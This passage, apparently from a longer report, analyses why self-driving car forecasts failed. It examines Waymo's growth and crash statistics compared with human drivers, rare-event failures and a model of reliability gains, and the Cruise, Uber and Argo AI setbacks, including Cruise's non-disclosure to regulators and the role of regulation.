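Many people blame demonstrations for the mistaken forecasts, and they are partly right. In *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, Pratt told Ackerman that most miles are so easy that people can drive them while daydreaming, but a few are very hard, and a car can do without a driver only if it can handle the hard ones. A demonstration consists mostly of easy miles, and someone who watches the failure rate fall on those will expect equally fast progress on the rest.

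But people who saw the same cars came to very different conclusions. Thrun had watched the cars complete Google's ten routes when he gave his cautious estimate. Brooks rode safely in a Google car on a freeway in 2012, the year of Brin's promise, but became one of the industry's best-known doubters. The demonstrations can therefore explain why optimism was possible in 2012, but not who became an optimist. They explain even less about Musk, who kept promising full autonomy within a year or two long after his earlier dates had passed. By then, Kahneman and Tversky's formula would have given his forecasts almost no weight.

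Financial motives better explain why these forecasts were repeated. Brooks accuses Musk of using them to raise Tesla's share price, and Pratt told Ackerman that most companies at CES were "here to sell". The same motives make a company more likely to publicise a forecast of driverless taxis in two years than one of driverless taxis in fifteen, so any collection of public promises will skew optimistic. Pratt claimed to be free of this pressure because Toyota had no trouble selling cars, but a carmaker with no driverless taxi to launch also benefits when the public expects less.

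Incentives don't explain everything either. Kahneman's colleagues had nothing to sell, yet their project slipped by 300%. Urmson had something to sell in 2019, as chief executive of the self-driving start-up Aurora, yet he said driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to phase in. He had once hoped they would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence. Leading Google's project for years seems to have shaped his later forecast more than the need for investors did. Waymo has also raised billions of dollars, and it has generally opened in the cities it named, roughly when it said it would.

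Vague wording made many forecasts impossible to score, including Brin's, and it lets Brooks dispute that his own forecast was wrong. Pratt pointed out that "full autonomy" could describe a car in its own empty lane, which is hardly different from a train, or a car in Rome's worst traffic in the rain. Investors could therefore imagine something much harder than the company meant. Vagueness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors, though, since the precise forecast of a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 also failed.

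None of the three explanations is enough alone. Early demonstrations and ordinary overconfidence could have led an honest forecaster to miss by as much as Brin did. Incentives are the more likely cause when a forecaster misses year after year without ever predicting a longer wait. Errors from demonstrations and overconfidence should shrink as people gain experience, as Urmson's did, but errors from incentives may not necessarily do so.

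### Did the pessimists miss the growth after 2023?

At the start of 2024, sceptics of driverless cars seemed to have been right. Cruise had suspended its service a few months earlier, and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. A year before that, Brooks had called self-driving taxis "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*.

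Waymo, however, was still operating. It went from a target of 100 rides a week in late 2020 to about 400,000 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. Anyone who took the missed 2021 deadlines as a sign that the technology had stalled was badly wrong about the next three years. The optimists had made a similar mistake by extrapolating from a short run of recent events.

Brooks partly avoided it. In January 2026, when Waymo was in five cities, he thought it had a good chance of reaching ten by the end of the year, and it passed ten by September. He may still be right about profit, because ridership can grow without it. He put Waymo's annual revenue at about $350 million and did not suggest that this covered its costs.

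Brooks also argues, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, that getting a machine to work for a few dozen satisfied customers is far easier than supplying and supporting it everywhere, and that people regularly confuse the two. Waymo's growth does not refute this, because even in San Francisco, where he says it has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles, its fleet is tiny compared with the number of ordinary cars. His forecast of no more than 49 big cities before 2028 will be wrong only if Waymo and its competitors expand several times faster in 2027 than they did in 2026.

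## Waymo's record and the long tail of rare events

Waymo's driverless service began small, covering about 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020, roughly what five or six Americans drive in a year. That figure comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. The service expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and in 2024 it covered nearly 40 million miles in the three areas combined.

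| Up to | Total driverless miles | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | About 10 million | |
| End of 2024 | About 50 million | 40 million in a year |
| End of 2025 | 170.7 million | 120 million in a year |
| End of March 2026 | Just over 220 million | 50 million in three months |
| End of June 2026 | 271.3 million | 50 million in three months |

All these figures originally come from Waymo, because no national rule requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage, although California's regulator publishes figures for that state. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring robotaxis, gives the total for 2025. The June total comes from a Waymo safety page that covers only Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so the true total is somewhat higher. American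 drivers together cover that distance in about 45 minutes.

Waymo's yearly mileage tripled in 2025, but its mileage hardly grew between the first and second quarters of 2026. Growth then picked up, at least in California, where Hubbard reports an 18% rise in the third quarter. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cumulative total would have reached roughly 325 million miles by the end of September.

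### Cities, cars and rides in 2026

Published counts of Waymo's cities in 2026 range from six to 15, partly because the company kept opening new ones. Early in the year, Waymo counted six metropolitan areas in *Accelerating our global growth*. In May, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counted 10, and *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (IBTimes UK) counted 11. The difference is probably San Antonio, where Waymo had suspended its service. In September, Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14, the number Waymo gives. Herger wrote 13, but his table has 14 rows, and he notes that counting San José separately from San Francisco would make 15.

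The number of cities Waymo serves also depends on whether waiting-list service counts. Waymo began carrying people from a waiting list in Dallas and Houston in February 2026, but did not open the service to everyone with the app until August. A count from the spring could fairly include or exclude both cities.

Recall notices give the best count of Waymo's cars, since a recall has to cover every vehicle with the faulty software. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in April 2026 and 4,488 in November (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The fleet grew 18% in those seven months, after more than doubling in the previous year. It is also spread very unevenly. In September, San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars and Los Angeles more than 900, but Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio had only dozens each.

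Ride counts are less certain. Waymo reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the 2024 figure, and by May 2026 it claimed more than half a million a week. Herger gives an improbable 4 million a month, assuming 1.4 million in the Bay Area alone, but state data show only 1.53 million for all of California in September. If both figures were right, each car in Los Angeles would give about five rides a day and each car in San Francisco nearly forty. The 1.4 million was more likely the statewide total.

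California had about 55% of Waymo's cars in September. If it also had 55% of the rides, the national total would be about 650,000 a week. Cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy, so the top of the earlier estimate, 700,000, looks slightly too high.

Waymo's mileage has become a poor guide to how much customers use the service. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of its miles in California had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the second. Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a taxi has to reach its next passenger. But miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter, while the number of rides fell by 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that they were badly positioned while freeway service returned.

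### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Deaths on the road are so rare that even a long record without one can be weak evidence of safety. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car with the same death rate would have a 58% chance of completing 50 million miles without a death.

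The formula for Stanley's chance of finishing the desert race applies here. If deaths happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, an observer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

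Waymo probably passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, but it has not met the condition, because at least one of its driverless cars has been in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody blames the Waymo for that death, but the human rate also includes people who were hit while waiting at a light, so a fair comparison has to count it. With one death, the 95% limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. With two deaths, the distance needed is nearly 580 million miles.

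The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways. Teoh and colleagues counted human drivers' crashes on ordinary streets in the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024. Those drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes.

Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death by June 2026, but the company does not say how many were fatal. If only one was, a fleet as dangerous as local human drivers would have had about a 2% chance of so few fatal crashes. If all three were, the chance would be about 15%, too high to rule out luck. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a significant result on deaths. Instead, it cites a study in which it simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, with its software replacing one of the human drivers.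 The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's own simulation of its software.

Less serious events are much quicker to measure. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 5 million miles, so 14 million miles without one would show that a car is safer in that respect. The same rule applies to any repeated task. If a robot folds 3,000 shirts in a row without a mistake, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts. At two minutes a shirt, that test takes 100 hours. Proving that cars were safe took a long time because the failure that matters most is so rare. A robot maker would face the same delay only for failures that are as rare and serious, such as a robot starting a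 fire.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes through June 2026 with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The estimate starts with police crash records for passenger cars on streets other than freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human figure to account for the 32% not reported to the police. Waymo's own figure includes every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it.

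On this basis, Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened, and 82% fewer with any injury. Waymo had only three of the serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because a count that small is strongly affected by chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo had about 180 crashes with any injury, so the range for that reduction is much narrower, from about 79% to 85%.

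| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

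Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues studied an earlier set of two-vehicle rear-end collisions that caused injuries. A driverless Waymo was hit from behind in 13 and hit the car in front in two. Per mile, Waymos hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. No software can prevent every crash that another driver causes, so Waymo's injury rate may never get close to zero.

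Teoh and colleagues also provide the best independent check on the main result. They read the reports of 977 incidents that companies had filed with the federal government, most of them trivial, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

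The two analyses have similar overall results but differ on San Francisco. Waymo calculates that its injury crash rate there was 90% below the human rate, the largest reduction in any city with a long record. Teoh and colleagues put the reduction at about 76%. For all crashes that a person would report, they put it at only 35%, the smallest in the three main cities. Much of the difference comes from the estimates of the human crash rate. Waymo expects 6.71 injury crashes per million miles from San Francisco's human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues expect 1.27, because they averaged over the whole urban area and did not add unreported crashes. Adding those would raise their figure by only about half, so most of the gap must come from whether Waymo is compared with drivers downtown or across the region. Downtown seems fairer, since many of the cars are there.

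The independent study also has weaknesses. It relies on a subjective judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report. Its estimate for cyclists is based on three Waymo crashes, so Waymo's true rate could be well below the human rate or several times higher. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. About half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Empty cars can't fully explain the reduction in injuries, however, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes was just as large.

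Critics also say that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This limits what the record shows about other roads, but it does not invalidate the comparison on the roads where Waymo drives. A more serious objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted people, so a car can beat it and still be worse than a careful driver. Nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but both comparison groups can still include drunk drivers.

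### Failures that appeared only at scale

A self-driving car can have an excellent average record and still make mistakes that hardly any human would. Engineers use "long tail" to mean the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to cause most of the remaining failures. Waymo encountered several of these situations only after driving more than 100 million miles.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses. The company updated the software in the autumn of 2025, but the local school district continued to record violations, and in December Waymo issued a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update sent over the air. The failure is surprising because the rule is simple. But a fault that looks negligible in one car, which seldom encounters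 a stopped school bus, soon causes repeated violations in a fleet of hundreds that encounters them every school day.

Flooding took longer to show up, perhaps because Waymo's first cities are mostly dry. On 4 April 2026 an empty Waymo got stuck in high water in San Antonio. On 20 April floodwater carried another into Salado Creek, and crews needed four days to recover it, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Cameras in Austin recorded Waymos stalling on a flooded street. Nobody was hurt. The cars had detected the water, but according to the recall notice, the software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways". The software also needed to judge that the car could not cross.

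Waymo first responded by changing its maps and restricting where its whole fleet could go in heavy rain while engineers worked on a permanent fix. This kept the cars out of danger by shrinking their operational design domain, but it didn't make them better at handling floods. A company can avoid a rare situation this way without losing much service, but if it avoided every hard situation, it would have very little service left to sell.

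On freeways, some cars drove past signs that closed a ramp and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Five months later it recalled its whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. On the same day it issued another recall because cars had not stayed stopped for police officers' hand signals. In 2012, Sergey Brin had already named construction zones as a weakness of Google's cars.

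A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymos standing in traffic, which shows that a rare event can affect many cars at once. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same time. Crash rates per mile are a poor measure of that risk.

### How much work each improvement takes

Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate a nine, because going from 99% success to 99.9% adds a nine. Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that every nine takes about the same amount of work. He counted a demonstration that works 90% of the time as only the first nine, and said Tesla got through two or three more in his five years there. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said that each nine takes ten times as much work as the one before.

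Taken literally, these claims lead to very different forecasts. If the first nine takes a year of work, reaching the fifth takes five years of work in total by Karpathy's account and 11,111 by Dolgov's. Both men have worked on driverless cars for years, so they probably mean different things by "work".

A simple model shows how both could be right. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its main number for real roads. Suppose that engineers could list every hazard in order from the most common to the rarest, and that a car meets hazard number i with a frequency proportional to

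i^(−a)

The number a measures how quickly hazards get rarer from one to the next. If a is 2, the tenth hazard is a hundred times rarer than the first, and the hundredth is ten thousand times rarer. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each hazard the first time one of their cars meets it.

After n miles, the fleet has probably met the hazards that occur more than about once in n miles. There are roughly n^(1/a) of these. The remaining danger is the combined frequency of all the rarer ones, and adding them up gives

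unseen risk ∝ n^(−(a−1)/a)

If a is 2, this becomes one divided by the square root of n. With 100 times as many miles, the fleet meets ten times as many hazards, and the unseen risk falls to a tenth. Each further nine therefore needs 100 times as many miles as the company has already driven. But if total mileage doubles at regular intervals, multiplying it by 100 always takes the same amount of time, so every nine takes the same number of years.

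Waymo's total mileage doubled about every seven months in 2025 and every nine or ten months in the first half of 2026. The table applies both rates.

| Value of a | Miles needed for one nine | Years if mileage doubles every 7 months | Years if it doubles every 9.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000 times the total so far | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 100 times | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 32 times | 2.9 | 3.9 |
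| Very large | 10 times | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Each additional nine of reliability requires at least a tenfold increase in miles, so even Dolgov's figure would be optimistic. If mileage grows at a steady percentage rate, every nine takes the same number of years, as Karpathy says.

Waymo's record can't show which value of a is right. Its injury crash rate was 80% below the human rate after 7.1 million miles, in an early comparison that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, and 82% below it after 271 million. With a at 2, the model predicts a sixfold fall in unseen risk between those two mileages, and the injury figures show no similar fall. But other drivers cause many of these crashes, and Waymo moved onto harder streets over the same period, so its cars may have improved a great deal at the things they control without changing the overall injury crash rate much.

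The assumption that engineers fix a hazard as soon as a car encounters it is clearly too generous. School buses and closed freeways both needed more than one attempt. Hazards also vary by place, since flooded roads are very rare in Phoenix but ordinary in San Antonio in spring. Other effects would speed progress up. Engineers can anticipate some hazards and practise them in simulation, and a system that learns to handle one kind of obstacle may handle similar new ones. Real progress could be slower or faster than in the model, depending on which of these effects is stronger.

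The result also depends heavily on how fast Waymo's mileage grows. With a = 2, Waymo would need to drive about 27 billion miles to reach its next nine after June 2026, which is less than 1% of what Americans drive in a year. That would take four or five years at the doubling rates in the table, but more than 130 years at a constant 50 million miles a quarter.

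## The Cruise collision of 2023 and the causes of delay

Driving more miles helps a self-driving company only while it has the permits and money to continue. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, was Waymo's main American rival until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023. Cruise lost its Californian permits three weeks later and its funding a little over a year after that.

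Most of the evidence comes from two reviews that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car. Both reviews appear in Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). The safety engineer Koopman (2024) used them in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* to reconstruct the collision second by second. He advises readers to assume that both reviews show Cruise in the best possible light.

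### What the car detected and did

At about 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. The light turned green and both set off. A woman then began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
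|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph, and its software soon predicts that she will cross its lane |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has sped up to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
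| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to steer and brake, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.8 | It stops, then moves off again within a tenth of a second |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The two accounts differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points to Exponent's own finding that braking at the moment she entered the lane would have avoided any contact. The published speeds allow a rough check. Stopping from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of about 0.5 g if the brakes act at once, or 0.7 g if they take a fifth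 of a second. A car with good tyres on a dry road can brake that hard, so a computer could have stopped in time, though narrowly, while a person would have needed a second or more to react and would have hit her.

A human driver might have braked earlier, though. The Cruise car travelled about 77 feet between the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and hitting her itself. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to the first impact and then braked at 0.7 g would have stopped in about 54 feet. Exponent thinks surprise, glare or the windscreen pillar could have prevented a human from reacting in time. The Cruise car's camera recorded the Nissan hitting her, but its software did not slow the car in response.

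Nobody disputes that the car should have stayed where it first stopped. Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. After a collision, the software used the objects it had been tracking just beforehand to work out which part of the car had been hit. The laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. This made the car try to pull over in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but it drove on because its map had the lane's edge wrongly labelled.

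The dragging ended only because the woman's body held back a wheel, and the software treated the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a mechanical fault. Otherwise the dragging might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over.

Pulling over is usually sensible, and San Francisco officials had often complained about robotaxis that stopped and blocked the road. Koopman suggests these complaints may have influenced the design. Exponent found no hardware or software faults, so the car did roughly what Cruise had built it to do, in a situation Cruise had not planned for.

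Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the collision an extremely rare "edge case" and kept the fleet running. He had some evidence that it was rare. It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles, and human drivers in Waymo's areas have a crash with a serious injury or death about once in that distance. One crash can't show whether Cruise's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. But Exponent also wrote that an alert human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

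### What Cruise told officials

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted on the company's internal chat that the car had moved again after hitting the woman. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials later that day. The company planned to play a 45-second video at those meetings and wait for questions.

Internet problems disrupted the video in three of the meetings, including those with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those two meetings, although one of its lawyers had called it the "biggest issue" while preparing for the NHTSA meeting. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the whole video that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

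Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but it left the dragging out of two written reports to the agency. It also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after its managers had learned otherwise.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. According to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV had decided that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the collision, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down.

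Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. In November 2024, however, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to impede or influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000. A separate NHTSA penalty brought the total to $2 million, according to CarPro.

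### How General Motors came to leave

The DMV's order applied only in California and still allowed Cruise to test there with a safety driver. A few days later, Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars everywhere else, and it then recalled 950 of them to change how they respond to a collision. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and cut 24% of its staff. Arizona and Texas had not withdrawn their permission, but Cruise never restarted its driverless service in either state.

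General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. GM (2024) cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and resources needed to scale up the business. The company expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and it moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance, where the human stays responsible.

Reports differ on how much General Motors invested in Cruise. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts the investment at more than $10 billion since 2016. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* cites company filings that show $2.4 billion invested, more than $10 billion in operating losses and less than $500 million in revenue, which means Cruise lost over $20 for every dollar of revenue. The two investment figures probably differ because they are based on different definitions of investment.

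### Uber's crash and the closure of Argo AI

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, but the software kept changing its classification of her. After each change, the software ignored her earlier movements when predicting where she would go.

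The software could not recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had not designed it to brake for an imminent collision (WNYC, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, 2019). Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving (European Transport Safety Council, *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*, 2019). The operator was therefore the only safeguard, and she was looking at her phone.

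The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major crashes, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and what it called insufficient oversight by Arizona. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 to Aurora, Chris Urmson's company.

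Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen jointly owned, closed in October 2022 without a comparable crash or a suspended permit. Five months earlier it had started driverless trips for its own staff in Miami and Austin. Ford's finance chief, John Lawler, said that profits were "a long way out" given the investment required, according to the Associated Press' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*. Ford's technology chief, Doug Field, said that building a robotaxi for a dense city was harder than putting a man on the Moon. Ford preferred to spend its money on driver assistance, which led Volkswagen to leave too (Fortune, 2022). Ford took a $2.7 billion charge on its stake, the Associated Press reported.

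### Separating the causes

The delays in these cases had four kinds of cause: the technology failed, an authority withheld permission, the company behaved badly, or the money ran out. Waymo's early service in Phoenix is a useful comparison because the company survived.

| Case | Technology | Permission | Conduct | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Could not settle on what it had detected | Few conditions before the crash; Arizona then suspended testing | Disabled a safeguard and supervised operators poorly | Uber sold the unit |
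| Argo AI, 2022 | Driverless only in small trials | No obstacle to its trials in Miami or Austin | No comparable failure | Ford and Volkswagen stopped paying |
| Cruise, 2023–24 | Misjudged a collision and drove on | Suspended in California only | Did not tell regulators about the dragging | General Motors stopped paying |
| Waymo in Phoenix, 2018–20 | Needed safety drivers for about two more years | Arizona did not require them | No comparable failure | Alphabet, its parent, kept paying |

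These causes triggered one another, so a forecaster can't add up the delay from each. It is better to ask, for each cause, whether a dependable service would have come sooner without it.

If Cruise's car had stayed still after the impact, there would have been no dragging for the company to omit from its reports. If Cruise had told the DMV everything on the first day, it might have kept its permits or lost them only briefly, but it would still have had to fix the cars. If the DMV had lacked the power to suspend permits, Cruise would have kept more cars in service, all with the same fault until the company decided to fix it. The suspension delayed Cruise's service much more than it delayed a dependable one.

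The effect of funding is harder to separate from that of technical delay. Ford stopped funding Argo, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise, because each had concluded that a profitable robotaxi was too far away to justify the cost, though neither company had run out of money. A five-year technical delay adds $5 billion to a programme that costs $1 billion a year, and most owners will eventually refuse to pay. Alphabet was unusually patient, and provided $13 billion of the $16 billion that Waymo raised in February 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026).

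Bad conduct seriously harmed Cruise and Uber, but it can't explain the industry-wide delay, because Waymo and Argo were also late without any comparable scandal. Problems with the technology delayed all four companies.

### Was regulation the main brake?

The slow arrival of driverless cars is hard to blame on regulators, because Arizona and Texas had permissive rules early on. Arizona's governor invited companies to test in 2015, and by March 2018 the state had set out simple terms for cars with nobody inside. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars and stopped cities from making their own rules. It did not require companies to get state authorisation until a further law in 2025.

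California was much stricter. A company there needs DMV permits for testing with a driver, for testing without one and for public deployment. It needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the two agencies have overlapping powers. The city wanted the CPUC to set safety requirements before it allowed any expansion.

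| Place | Law allowed driverless service from | Driverless service began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018 at the latest | October 2020 (Waymo) | 2.6 years |
| Texas | September 2017 | About the end of 2022 (Cruise) | About 5 years |
| California, with fares | November 2020 | June 2022 (Cruise) | 1.6 years |
| New York City | No rules for it in February 2026 | None | |

Companies were legally allowed to run driverless cars in Arizona and Texas for years before they did so. The gap in Texas is misleadingly long because companies chose to work elsewhere first. Arizona is the better test because Waymo was already running cars there and wanted to remove the drivers.

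In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Self-Driving Cars*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that Waymo's safety drivers had to take over about once every 5,000 miles in 2016, though he suspects that the company left out some cases. At that rate, the 1,000-taxi fleet from the earlier examples would need 30 takeovers a day. Waymo seems to have believed that a national service was close, because by 2018 it had ordered some 60,000 vehicles. But it kept its safety drivers for about two years after launching in Phoenix that year. Lee thinks that rare situations, such as the scene of a fire or a crash, were harder than Waymo had expected.

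California's permit process did delay Waymo. The company applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and the CPUC approved the application the following August, over the city's objections. Those eight months were a small part of the fourteen years between the start of Google's project and the approval. The need for permits may also have reduced investment, because investors will pay less for a technology that half the country might refuse to allow. But in their announcements, Ford and General Motors blamed the time and money they still needed to spend, not state permits.

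Legal permission matters more now that the cars work. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but Claims Journal reports that it moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. In New York City, it had a permit to test with a human operator but no way to apply to run a driverless service. The law did little to delay the first robotaxi service, but it could become a major cause of delay for a service that covers most large American cities.

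### Did permissive states go too early?

Arizona's openness to testing did attract a company that was not ready to test on public roads. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where one killed Herzberg fifteen months later. The NTSB later called for safety requirements for tests on public roads.

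Permissive rules did not produce a premature public driverless service in Phoenix, because Waymo held back when the law would have let it go ahead. Cruise expanded too fast in California, even though it had every permit it needed. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise to expand despite the city's objections. According to Koopman, one of its cars collided with a fire truck a week later, injuring a passenger, and the DMV asked the company to scale back. The collision with the pedestrian came less than two months after that. These few cases suggest that a company's own caution affected safety more than the number of permits it had to collect.

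### Federal rules, China and the United Kingdom

Federal law mostly obstructs cars without a steering wheel or pedals. American safety standards assume that a car has both, so a manufacturer needs an exemption to leave them out, and an exemption normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. General Motors had designed a shuttle for Cruise without either, and shelved it in July 2024 partly because of regulatory uncertainty. Waymo avoided the problem by fitting its equipment to ordinary Jaguars.

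The federal government has since begun to relax these rules. In August 2025 NHTSA allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to demonstrate vehicles without manual controls on public roads. A month later the agency announced plans to rewrite several standards that assume a human driver. Early in 2026, members of the House of Representatives proposed raising the limit to 90,000 vehicles.

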